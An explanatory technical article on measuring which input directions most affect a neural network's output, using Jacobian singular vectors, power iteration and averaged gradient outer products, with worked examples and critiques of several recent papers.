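# Finding the input directions a neural network is most sensitive to: Jacobian and Hessian eigenvectors and their limits

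## Input sensitivity, derivatives and the linear algebra behind them

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function from one list of numbers to another. Such a function usually responds strongly to some small input changes and hardly at all to others of the same size.

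Spectral methods look for the input directions that most affect a network's output. They differentiate the output with respect to the input, arrange the derivatives in a matrix, and compute that matrix's leading singular vectors or eigenvectors. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, added such directions to photographs to test whether the changes that most affect a network's response are also the ones people notice. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, used such directions to steer the models away from copying their training images.

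### Which small change moves the output most?

An image classifier takes an input x, a list of d pixel brightness values, and produces an output f(x), a list of m logits, which are the scores for each class before conversion to probabilities. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each) and m is 10. Suppose we add a small change εv to the image, where the vector v has length 1 and gives the direction of the change, and the number ε gives its size. Fixing the length of v lets us compare directions using changes of the same size. We measure length in both inputs and outputs as Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. We want to find the v that moves f(x + εv) farthest from f(x).

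Trying every direction in 3,072 dimensions is hopeless, but derivatives make it unnecessary. For a single output, the gradient ∇f is the list of its d partial derivatives, one for each input number. The output changes along v at the rate ∇f · v, which is largest when v points the same way as the gradient. With m outputs there are m gradients. Stacked as rows they form the Jacobian J, a matrix with m rows and d columns whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a small step,

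f(x + εv) ≈ f(x) + εJv,

so the output moves by about ε times the length of Jv, written ‖Jv‖. The letters keep these meanings throughout: d inputs, m outputs, J for the Jacobian at one input, and N for the number of sampled inputs when a method averages over many.

For a smooth function, the error in this approximation shrinks with the square of ε. Many networks instead use the ReLU, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero and passes positive ones unchanged. *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix* (Wang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016) shows how to write J for these networks as a product of matrices. At a given x, every ReLU is either on or off, and J is the product of the weight matrices after the rows for the units that are off are set to zero. J describes the network exactly for all nearby inputs that leave the same units on. Inputs that produce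 a different on-off pattern have a different matrix, and a network with H hidden units can have up to 2ᴴ such matrices.

Unless the network is linear, its most sensitive direction can depend on the input x. J doesn't determine how far x is from the next region.

### From the longest Jv to an eigenvector

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor is its eigenvalue. The search for the longest Jv turns into an eigenvector problem once one squares the length:

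‖Jv‖² = (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The d-by-d matrix JᵀJ is symmetric, so it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are never negative, because each is the squared length of some Jvᵢ. Any unit direction v is a mixture c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d whose squared coefficients add up to 1, and substituting the mixture gives

‖Jv‖² = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_dc_d².

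This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest, λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when all the weight is on v₁. The most sensitive direction is therefore v₁, the top eigenvector of JᵀJ. Among the directions perpendicular to v₁, the most sensitive is v₂, and the remaining eigenvectors follow in the same way. The sign is arbitrary because v₁ and −v₁ move the output equally far in opposite directions.

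The singular value decomposition gives the same information without forming JᵀJ. It writes J as a sum σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the vᵢ are the perpendicular input directions just found, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit directions in output space, and the singular value σᵢ is the square root of λᵢ. A small change in the input along vᵢ moves the output along uᵢ, σᵢ times as far. In sensitivity analysis, the top singular vector is v₁, which textbooks call the leading right singular vector (u₁ is the left one).

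A 2-by-2 case from the textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* shows all of this with small numbers. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and at some input

J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], so that JᵀJ = [[25, 20], [20, 25]].

The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 45 and 5, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2.

| Direction v | Jv | Length of Jv |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), first input alone | (3, 4) | 5 |
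| (0, 1), second input alone | (0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1)/√2, both up together | (3, 9)/√2 | √45 ≈ 6.71 |
| (−1, 1)/√2, one down, one up | (−3, 1)/√2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

Testing the inputs one at a time would show that they are equally important, but it would miss that raising both together moves the output three times as far as raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. The example also shows that the singular vectors of J can differ from its eigenvectors. J has eigenvalues 3 and 5, and the eigenvector for 5 is (0, 1), which is not the most sensitive direction. A Jacobian with different numbers of inputs and outputs has no eigenvectors.

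The shape of J also limits the number of sensitive directions, because J has at most min(m, d) nonzero singular values. With one output there is only one, equal to the length of the gradient, and v₁ is the gradient's direction. With ten logits there are at most ten, so at least 3,062 of the 3,072 perpendicular input directions for a CIFAR-10 image have no first-order effect on the logits. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that typically only 10 to 15 singular values differ appreciably from zero in a network trained on CIFAR-10. That count is for an inner representation, not the logits, so it suggests an effect of training only if the representation has many more than 15 dimensions.

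### Finding the top direction without writing down J

The Jacobian of a real network can be very large. Plenoptic, a Python library that computes these directions for models of vision, has a tutorial in which the input is a 128-by-128 colour image, or 49,152 numbers. The output is the 65,536 numbers in an early layer of an image classifier. J would then have about 3.2 billion entries, and JᵀJ about 2.4 billion.

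Automatic differentiation avoids this problem by applying the chain rule to each elementary operation of a program as it runs. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) describe its two modes in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*. Forward mode carries the effect of an input vector v through the layers to the output, and one pass yields Jv, a Jacobian-vector product. Reverse mode starts with a vector w of m numbers at the output and works back to the input, and one pass yields Jᵀw, a vector-Jacobian product. (Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, is reverse mode with a single output, the training error.) Neither mode builds J. As *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018) explains, this saves computation because each pass sends one vector through the layers instead of multiplying whole matrices together. Libraries such as JAX support both modes.

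Power iteration combines the two products:

1. Start with a random direction v.
2. Compute Jv with a forward pass, then feed the result into a reverse pass to get JᵀJv.
3. Divide by the length of the result, and repeat from step 2 until v stops changing.

The method works because each round multiplies the v₁ part of the mixture by λ₁, the v₂ part by λ₂, and so on, so the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. The length in step 3 converges to λ₁. In the 2-by-2 example, starting from (1, 0), the first three rounds give (0.781, 0.625), (0.716, 0.698) and (0.708, 0.706), and the true answer is (0.707, 0.707). The v₂ part shrinks ninefold relative to the v₁ part each round, because 45/5 = 9. Convergence is much slower when the top two eigenvalues are close. If λ₁ exceeds λ₂ by one per cent, halving the relative size of the v₂ part takes about 70 rounds.

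Berardino and colleagues started the iteration from white noise. To find the least sensitive direction as well, they ran it a second time on JᵀJ − λ₁I, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting λ₁I turns the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ into the one farthest from zero. The plenoptic tutorial compares both results with an exact computation on a linear model with 25 inputs and 10 outputs. The most sensitive directions match, while the least sensitive ones differ. Both of the latter are correct, because with ten outputs at least fifteen perpendicular directions have eigenvalue zero, and so does any combination of them. If the largest eigenvalue were exactly tied, v₁ would be undetermined in the same way.

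*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses subspace iteration to find several top directions at once. Each round applies the same two products to a batch of vectors, then makes the vectors perpendicular to one another again. Without this second step, they would all converge towards v₁.

Power iteration is unnecessary when a network has few inputs or few outputs, because one can compute the whole Jacobian directly. This takes d forward-mode passes or m reverse-mode passes, and according to Baydin and colleagues, each pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function itself. For a ten-class classifier, ten reverse passes give all of J. One can then find the top eigenvector u₁ of the 10-by-10 matrix JJᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀJ, and convert it into the input direction v₁ = Jᵀu₁/σ₁.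 Power iteration becomes worthwhile when inputs and outputs both number in the thousands.

Even then, computing σ₁ can be too slow to run inside a training loop. To penalise σ₁ during training, Jaziri and colleagues used k reverse passes to compute only k combinations of the rows of J, then took the largest singular value of that smaller matrix. Because the coefficient vectors of these combinations are perpendicular and of unit length, this method can underestimate σ₁ but never overestimate it.

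Running the network twice gives a crude estimate of the derivative along a direction v, (f(x + hv) − f(x))/h. A large step h adds error from the function's curvature, while a very small one loses digits to rounding because the two outputs are nearly equal. Each direction takes little compute, so the estimate is useful for checking derivative code.

### An inner activation as the input

The same algebra applies when x is a set of numbers inside the network instead of an image. A network computes in layers, so one can treat the numbers at any layer (the activation) as the input and the remaining layers as f. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this with a 256-number activation in a network for neutrino physics. J is then the Jacobian of the small output network that takes the activation as input, and ‖Jv‖ measures how strongly its prediction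 responds to a small change in the activation along v. The study checked its Jacobians against finite differences.

In language models, researchers usually take derivatives with respect to the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each token position (a token is a word or piece of a word). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) differentiate the final-layer residual stream with respect to the stream at an earlier layer. A small change at one position can affect that position and every later one, so each such pair of positions has its own Jacobian. Multiplying that Jacobian by the matrix that turns the final-layer stream into logits, the model's word scores, gives the first-order effect on those scores. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues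 (2026) computed Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four open language models, and they stress that each Jacobian holds only near the activation where they computed it.

Analyzing only the layers after some intermediate layer measures sensitivity to changes in that layer's activations rather than in the input. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the Jacobian of the later layers times the Jacobian of the earlier ones. The later layers may respond strongly to a direction that no small change to the input can produce, and such a direction never appears among the top directions in pixel space.

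### Derivatives in the weights are another subject

In most papers on the Hessian eigenvectors of neural networks, the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reviews the standard finding that this matrix has a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones, whose number tends to follow the number of classes. Each eigenvector is a direction of change in the weights, so it can be traced to particular layers. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) locates many of the leading eigenvectors in the layer that produces a language model's word scores. Input directions can't be assigned to layers in this way, because they are changes to the image or the activation with every weight held fixed.

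"Jacobian" is also an ambiguous search term. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the initial ones, and its singular vectors are again directions in weight space. Weight space can have far more dimensions than input space. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks of Wang and colleagues had 46 million weights and 3,072 inputs. The PyTorch function that computes Jacobians can differentiate with respect to either weights or inputs, depending on one argument.

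The two kinds of derivative do meet in the first layer, where the network multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, write g for the derivative of a single output with respect to the product W₁x. The gradient in the input is then W₁ᵀg and the gradient in the first-layer weights is gxᵀ, from which it follows that

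‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇f in W₁‖,

where ‖W₁‖ is the top singular value of W₁. In their experiments on two image networks, training runs that ended with small weight gradients also ended with small input gradients. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) objects that the inequality does not explain this correlation by itself, because of the factor in front. For finding directions the limitation is more basic: the inequality compares two lengths, and a bound on the length of the input gradient leaves open which way it points.

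## The most sensitive directions at a single input

The top singular vector of a Jacobian depends on the input where you compute it and on which of the network's values you treat as the output.

### The choice of output

Researchers differentiate all of a classifier's logits, a single logit, the probabilities or an inner representation, and each choice can give a different top direction. For example, the earlier matrix J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] could be the Jacobian of the two logits of a classifier that gives each class a probability of one half at this input.

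| Output | Most sensitive direction | Length of output change per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Second logit | (0.62, 0.78) | 6.40 |
| Both logits | (0.71, 0.71) | 6.71 |
| Both probabilities | (0.20, 0.98) | 1.80 |

The top direction for a single logit is that logit's gradient, which is a row of J. The second logit's gradient is more than twice as long as the first's, so it has more influence on the top direction for both logits together.

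The softmax function converts logits z₁, …, z_m into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is SJ, where S = diag(p) − ppᵀ and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a ten-class classifier has at most nine perpendicular directions that affect them. In the example, only the difference between the two logits matters, and the second input changes that difference fastest.

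S also shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. For the same J, the probabilities respond 250 times more weakly when they are 0.999 and 0.001 than when they are both 0.5. A small change to a confidently classified image can therefore change the logits a lot but barely change the probabilities.

If φ is the representation just before the last weight matrix W, the Jacobian of the logits is J_f = WJ_φ, so W can change which input directions are most sensitive. For example, if the J above were the Jacobian of a two-number representation and W multiplied only the first number by ten, the top direction would change from (0.71, 0.71) for the representation to almost exactly (1, 0) for the logits.

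The training loss is a single number, so it has only one sensitive direction, its gradient. For the cross-entropy loss used in classification, the gradient is J_fᵀ(p − e), where e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In *Neural Expansion*, the top five singular directions of the representation often contained 80 to 95 per cent of this gradient. Much of this overlap follows from the algebra. The gradient is a weighted sum of the singular vectors, and each weight includes the matching singular value as a factor, so the top directions tend to dominate when the singular values fall off steeply.

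### How far from the input the ranking holds

In a ReLU network, J gives the exact change in output for a step from the input until some hidden unit switches on or off. Up to that point, each hidden unit's pre-activation aⱼ is linear in the input, so a step of length t along v changes it to aⱼ + t(gⱼ · v), where gⱼ is the gradient of aⱼ with respect to the input. The first switch occurs at the smallest positive value of −aⱼ/(gⱼ · v) over all hidden units, a distance that depends on the direction v.

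For a smooth network, the error of the linear prediction is at most ½ε²M, where M bounds the length of the second derivative along the path. The linear term εJv is larger than this bound when ε is below 2‖Jv‖/M. If the curvature is similar in all directions, the linear prediction should therefore fail first along those where ‖Jv‖ is small.

*Neural Expansion* appears to report the opposite for a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. From each of 50 images, the study moved along 100 singular directions until the cosine of the angle between the true output and the linear prediction fell below 0.95. The distance was about 0.4 along the strongest directions and 1.2 along the weakest, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 before training. But the true and predicted outputs both included the starting value f(x). Along a weak direction both stay close to f(x), so the cosine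 stays high whether or not the derivative predicts the small change. The longer distances may only show that the output barely changes along those directions.

### Comparison with a random direction

A large response along v₁ means little without a baseline, and the obvious one is a random direction. The previous section wrote the squared response as ‖Jv‖² = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_dc_d², where the squared coefficients add up to 1. If v is equally likely to point anywhere, all d squared coefficients have the same average, which must be 1/d. Hence

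mean of ‖Jv‖² = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d = ‖J‖_F²/d.

Here ‖J‖_F² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of J. In the two-input example it is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, so the mean squared response is 25. The root-mean-square response is therefore 5, compared with a response of 6.71 for v₁.

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) analyses training with a formula that leads to the same result. Small random changes to the input with covariance matrix Σ give the output a covariance of approximately JΣJᵀ. For random unit vectors, Σ is the identity matrix divided by d, so the variances of all the outputs add up to ‖J‖_F²/d. The Frobenius norm can therefore be estimated without computing J, by adding noise to the input and measuring the variance of the outputs.

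The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, λ₁, is d/r times the mean eigenvalue, where the effective rank r is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by λ₁. A step along the top direction therefore moves the output √(d/r) times as far as an equal step in a typical (root-mean-square) random direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this factor is 55 if a single direction carries all the sensitivity, 17.5 if ten share it equally and 1.8 if a thousand do.

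Ten logits have at most ten sensitive directions, so on these images the ratio is at least 17.5 for any ten-class classifier, trained or not. For one logit and a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers, it is always 388. The most sensitive direction therefore always exceeds random directions by a wide margin when a network has many inputs and few outputs. Showing that training concentrated the sensitivity requires comparing the singular values with one another or with those of an untrained network.

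### How steep the spectra of trained networks are

Researchers use several measures of steepness, which can give very different results. Suppose one singular value is 10 and a hundred others are 1.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank r (often called stable rank) | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 2 |
| Entropy measure, squared singular values | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² | 20 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ² | 60.5 |
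| Entropy measure, singular values | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 89 |

*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) warns that, for weight matrices, the first measure can stay near one while many directions are active. It is still the right measure for comparisons with random directions, because √(d/r) is exact. The other measures better show how much sensitivity there is outside the top direction.

*Neural Expansion* reports 10 to 15 appreciable singular values, which implies an r of about 15 at most. The top direction would then move the representation at least 14 times as far as a typical random one. With a flat spectrum, the ratio would be only 1.7 in the study's fully connected CIFAR-10 network, whose representation has 1,024 numbers, but 6.9 in its ResNet-20, a small convolutional network whose representation has 64. *Neural Expansion* does not specify which network the count refers to, and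 the appendix it cites describes only an MNIST experiment. In the MNIST network, whose representation has 512 numbers, all 512 singular values were nonzero, and the spectrum flattened only around the 300th to 400th. The CIFAR-10 count is therefore weak evidence about trained networks in general.

Spectra may be steep partly because large singular values can grow faster during training. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026), a simplified ten-layer network learned to imitate a linear map of rank ten. According to the paper's theory, the top singular value s grows at each training step by an amount proportional to s^(2−2/L), where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, doubling s makes this increase about 3.5 times as large, other things equal. After the researchers fitted a scale factor, the prediction matched the shape of the measured growth. Training strongly changed only the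 top few singular values.

Language models have steep spectra too. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in three models, using activations from 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and multiplied the layers' Jacobians together. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, the entropy measure with squared singular values was 6.7. This measure is never smaller than r, so the top direction moves the final residual stream at least 25 times as far as a typical random one.

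Their comparison with an untrained network is more informative. In OLMo 3 7B, the measure fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so training did concentrate the sensitivity in this model. But Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on the last token's activation alone. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, and their Jacobians leave out the effect of shifting attention between tokens. The exact Jacobian for a whole prompt could have a different spectrum.

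### Jacobian effective rank in vision encoders

Chung and Kim tested whether the spectrum is related to what an image network can do. They used 26 pretrained vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, and computed the Jacobian of that list with respect to the pixels. Starting from 32 random perpendicular directions, they estimated 32 singular values at each of 100 photographs. Their "Jacobian effective rank" is the average participation ratio of these values, so it cannot exceed 32.

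They compared it with accuracy on a binding task, which tests whether an encoder registers which shape is where. The query might show a red circle to the left of a green square. Of four other images in different colours, one also shows a circle to the left of a square, and the encoder is correct if that image's embedding (the encoder's output) is the closest to the query's. Random guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy.

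The table shows four encoders, each trained on a different task. Barlow Twins learned to produce similar outputs for distorted copies of the same image while keeping its output features uncorrelated. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, DINOv2 learned to match the outputs of a teacher network, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

| Encoder | Jacobian effective rank, photographs | Same, random noise images | Binding accuracy |
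|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (ResNet-50) | 28.8 | 29.4 | 44.6% |
| MAE (ViT-B/16) | 27.9 | 19.1 | 18.2% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 24.2 | 14.5 | 30.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.8 | 18.3 | 13.8% |

Across all 26 encoders, Jacobian effective rank on photographs had a correlation of 0.69 with binding accuracy, while measures of how evenly the embeddings spread out had correlations of about 0.1 or less. Chung and Kim attribute the result to the training objectives. A penalty on correlated output features acts on JΣJᵀ and therefore on the Jacobian, while the other objectives constrain the Jacobian only along the gradient of their loss.

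On photographs, MAE's rank almost equals that of Barlow Twins, even though MAE's binding accuracy is below chance. Their ranks differ widely only on noise images.

Architecture is another problem, because the three encoders with the highest ranks and binding accuracies are the only ResNet-50s in the set. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.46. Chung and Kim found a correlation of 0.69 among 13 versions of CLIP on a different test, which used photographs and captions. That supports some link within one family of models, although 13 is a small sample.

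The ceiling of 32 limits what the measure can show. On noise images, untrained versions of the encoders averaged 30.9, and most were above 31. Values this high could come from 40 equally sensitive directions or from a thousand. After training, the measure fell in every encoder, by 12.5 on average but by only 2.5 in Barlow Twins, so training seems to make the leading part of the spectrum steeper.

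### The detached Jacobian

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computes singular vectors that decode into readable words, but the matrix they come from is not the true Jacobian. The method extends a property of simpler networks. The research company Arcadia Science (2025) explains that a ReLU network without biases (constants added in each layer) satisfies f(x) = Jx exactly. With the on-off pattern of its units held fixed, such a network only multiplies x by matrices.

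Transformers lack this property because they multiply the input by factors that themselves depend on the input. Golden holds these factors constant at three places:

1. Normalisation divides a vector x by its typical size, √var(x). Golden fixes the divisor at its value for the current input.
2. The SwiGLU activation in Llama models multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, entry by entry, where W and Z are weight matrices and Swish(a) = a · sigmoid(a). Golden fixes the first factor and differentiates only Zx.
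3. Attention adds up vectors from several token positions, using weights that a softmax computes from the input. Golden fixes the weights and differentiates only the vectors.

PyTorch's detach command makes automatic differentiation treat a quantity as a constant, which changes the derivatives but not the model's output. Differentiating the model this way gives the detached Jacobian J⁺, which has one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token's vector xᵢ.

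With the factors fixed and no biases, everything that remains is linear. A linear map with matrix A has A as its Jacobian and Ax as its output, so multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives back the output. For the whole model, the predicted output vector is

y = J⁺₀x₀ + J⁺₁x₁ + … + J⁺ₖxₖ.

Golden checked this on models with up to 14 billion weights and found relative errors below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the true output.

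However, accurate reconstruction is not evidence about sensitivity. For example, let f(x) = Ax/‖x‖ with A = [[3, 0], [0, 1]], and take x = (1, 0). Fixing ‖x‖ at 1 gives J⁺ = A, so J⁺x = (3, 0), which equals f(x) exactly. The top singular vector of J⁺ is (1, 0), with singular value 3. But moving x along (1, 0) only makes it longer, and dividing by ‖x‖ cancels that change, so the output stays the same. The true Jacobian is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and its most sensitive direction is (0, 1), perpendicular to the one from J⁺.

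Activation functions raise the same problem. For a plain Swish unit, Golden holds the sigmoid factor constant when computing the slope. Swish reaches its minimum at an input of about −1.28, where its true slope is zero but the detached slope is 0.22.

*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) splits the true Jacobian of an attention layer into a transport term, which is the effect with the attention weights held fixed, and a gating term, which is the effect of changing the weights. Detaching keeps only the transport term. For a single attention head, that term is the attention weight between two tokens times a fixed matrix, according to *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026). If a change to a word matters mainly because later words then attend to something else, J⁺ leaves out most of its effect.

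Golden does not present J⁺ as a local approximation. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), already gave that role to the ordinary Jacobian and described J⁺, the detached Jacobian, as the result of an alternative gradient path. Golden also argues that the neighbourhood of an input matters little in a language model, because real tokens occupy only isolated points in the space of input vectors. This is a reasonable defence of using J⁺ to explain one prediction, but not of using it to measure sensitivity, which describes how the output changes within that neighbourhood.

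Golden converts the left singular vectors into words with the matrix that produces the model's word scores, and matches each right singular vector to the tokens whose input vectors are closest to it in direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its left vectors decode to possible next words, including "most" and "first". Its right vectors match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that have no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", some lower-ranked vectors in the last layers decode to "coast", "span" and "deck". Vectors from the early layers are unintelligible.

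Golden also compared two smaller models on 100 short phrases. The first token's matrix had an average effective rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. For 21 phrases, the top left vectors of both models decoded to similar common continuations, such as "the", "a" and "what" after "To see". For 38 phrases, some of Qwen's lower-ranked vectors decoded to related words in other languages, such as the Chinese for "bicycle" and "vase" after "The broken".

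The algebra partly explains why the top left singular vector matches the predicted word. When J⁺ᵢ has an effective rank near one, J⁺ᵢxᵢ points almost along the top left singular vector of J⁺ᵢ, unless xᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the top right one. These products add up to the output, which decodes to the predicted word. The lower-ranked singular vectors are a better test of whether the decoding reveals anything new, and the evidence there comes from reading lists of decoded words.

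J⁺ shows how the parts of the current input add up to the current output. Finding the changes that would move the output most requires the ordinary Jacobian. Golden computes the leading singular vectors of J⁺ without forming the whole matrix, for prompts of up to 100 tokens. The same kind of iteration works for the ordinary Jacobian if the detach commands are removed.

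## Averaging squared sensitivity over many inputs

The direction a network is most sensitive to at one input may have little effect at another. To find directions that matter across a data set, one has to combine the Jacobians from many inputs, which can be done by averaging the matrices JᵀJ. The squared response vᵀJᵀJv is the same for v and −v, so the arbitrary signs of the singular vectors don't affect this average. Averaging the top singular vectors themselves would fail because v could cancel −v.

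For a single output, JᵀJ is the gradient times its own transpose, and the average is

C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

where E means the average over inputs drawn from a chosen sampling distribution. Machine-learning researchers call C the averaged gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives with respect to inputs i and j. For several outputs, C = E[JᵀJ], which is the sum of the matrices for the separate outputs. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, use the more general E[JᵀRJ], where the matrix R sets how much each output counts.

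Suppose a network with two inputs has the gradient (3, 1) at half of the sampled points and (−3, 1) at the other half. The outer products are [[9, 3], [3, 1]] and [[9, −3], [−3, 1]], and their average is C = [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. The top eigenvector of C is (1, 0), although the gradient doesn't point in that direction at any sampled point. The average gradient is (0, 1) because the first input's positive and negative effects cancel. Squaring the effects before averaging prevents this cancellation.

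Even with a single output, C can have up to d nonzero eigenvalues, because the gradient can point in different directions at different inputs.

### What the eigenvalues measure

Let w₁, …, w_d be the eigenvectors of C, perpendicular and of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Since Cwᵢ = λᵢwᵢ,

λᵢ = wᵢᵀCwᵢ = E[(wᵢᵀ∇f)(∇fᵀwᵢ)] = E[(∇f · wᵢ)²].

Each eigenvalue is therefore the mean squared derivative of f along its eigenvector, and the eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of the gradient. With several outputs, each eigenvalue is the mean of ‖Jwᵢ‖².

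No other k directions capture more of this total than the first k eigenvectors. To prove it, take any k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k. The amount they capture is

u₁ᵀCu₁ + … + u_kᵀCu_k = λ₁p₁ + … + λ_dp_d,

where pⱼ is the sum of the squares (u₁ · wⱼ)², …, (u_k · wⱼ)². Each pⱼ is the squared length of the shadow that wⱼ casts on the space spanned by the u's, so it lies between 0 and 1. The p's add up to k. The sum is largest when the first k eigenvalues get the full weight of 1 and the others get nothing, which gives λ₁ + … + λ_k. Choosing the first k eigenvectors as the u's achieves this.

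Users of principal component analysis often keep enough eigenvectors to reach some share of the total variance, say 90 per cent. The eigenvalues of C sum to the average squared slope, not the output variance. Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2014), in *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, argue that the rule has little justification for C, and they look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues instead. Such a gap may not exist. For example, if f = ‖x‖² and the inputs are independent standard normals, C is 4 times the identity matrix, so f is equally sensitive to every direction on average.

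In practice, one estimates C by drawing N inputs, computing the gradient at each, and averaging the outer products. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, C would have 22.7 billion entries, but one doesn't need to construct it. If the columns of G are the N gradients divided by √N, the estimate of C is GGᵀ, and one can work with the smaller matrix GᵀG instead, as with JJᵀ at a single input. With 1,000 photographs, GᵀG has only a million entries. Each estimated direction is a weighted sum of the sampled gradients, so N gradients give at most N directions.

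### From regression to neural networks

Statisticians studied C first. *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) traces it to Samarov, who in 1993 included it among several "average derivative functionals" for exploring an unknown regression function. Samarov had to estimate the gradients from noisy data. Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis applied the idea to simulations of chemical reactions, where the function is known but takes a lot of computation to run. Russi called the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace.

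In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) added bounds on the error from ignoring the remaining directions. Engineers want such bounds because the number of simulations needed to map out a function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In the solar-cell study, the cell's maximum power depended on five parameters, but one combination of them dominated, so the researchers could study the cell in one dimension.

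The name AGOP comes from work on neural networks by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. In *Learning Where to Steer*, Lu, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the matrix to a generative network that turns a vector of random noise into a candidate design. The input is the noise vector, and the output is a predicted score for the design. In all 47 tasks, a few noise directions dominated the spectrum. Across the pooled tasks, the number of directions their method used grew roughly as the 0.42 power of the input dimension, so a tenfold increase in dimension went with about 2.6 times as many directions.

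They fitted a simpler model, a Recursive Feature Machine, to the network's inputs and scores and averaged that model's gradients, because differentiating the network itself would have taken too much computation. The steep spectra therefore describe the network only to the extent that the simpler model's gradients match the network's.

### When the output depends on only a few combinations

C works best when f depends on the input only through a few weighted sums of its numbers. Such a function has the form f(x) = h(Ax), where A has k rows and d columns. Statisticians call it an index model, and approximation theorists a ridge function. By the chain rule, ∇f = Aᵀ∇h, so

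C = Aᵀ E[∇h ∇hᵀ] A.

The last step in computing Cv is multiplying by Aᵀ, so the result is a combination of the rows of A, whatever the matrix in the middle is. The range of C therefore lies within the row space of A, and C has at most k nonzero eigenvalues. It can have fewer if h does not depend on some of the combinations it takes as input.

With one row a, the gradient is h′(a · x) a, which points along a at every input, so any single nonzero gradient reveals the direction. Constantine, Dow and Wang illustrate this with f = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. The gradient at any point shows that f is constant along (0.3, −0.7). Ranking the inputs by how much each alone contributes to the output's variance puts x₁ (0.19) above x₂ (0.036), but doesn't reveal this direction.

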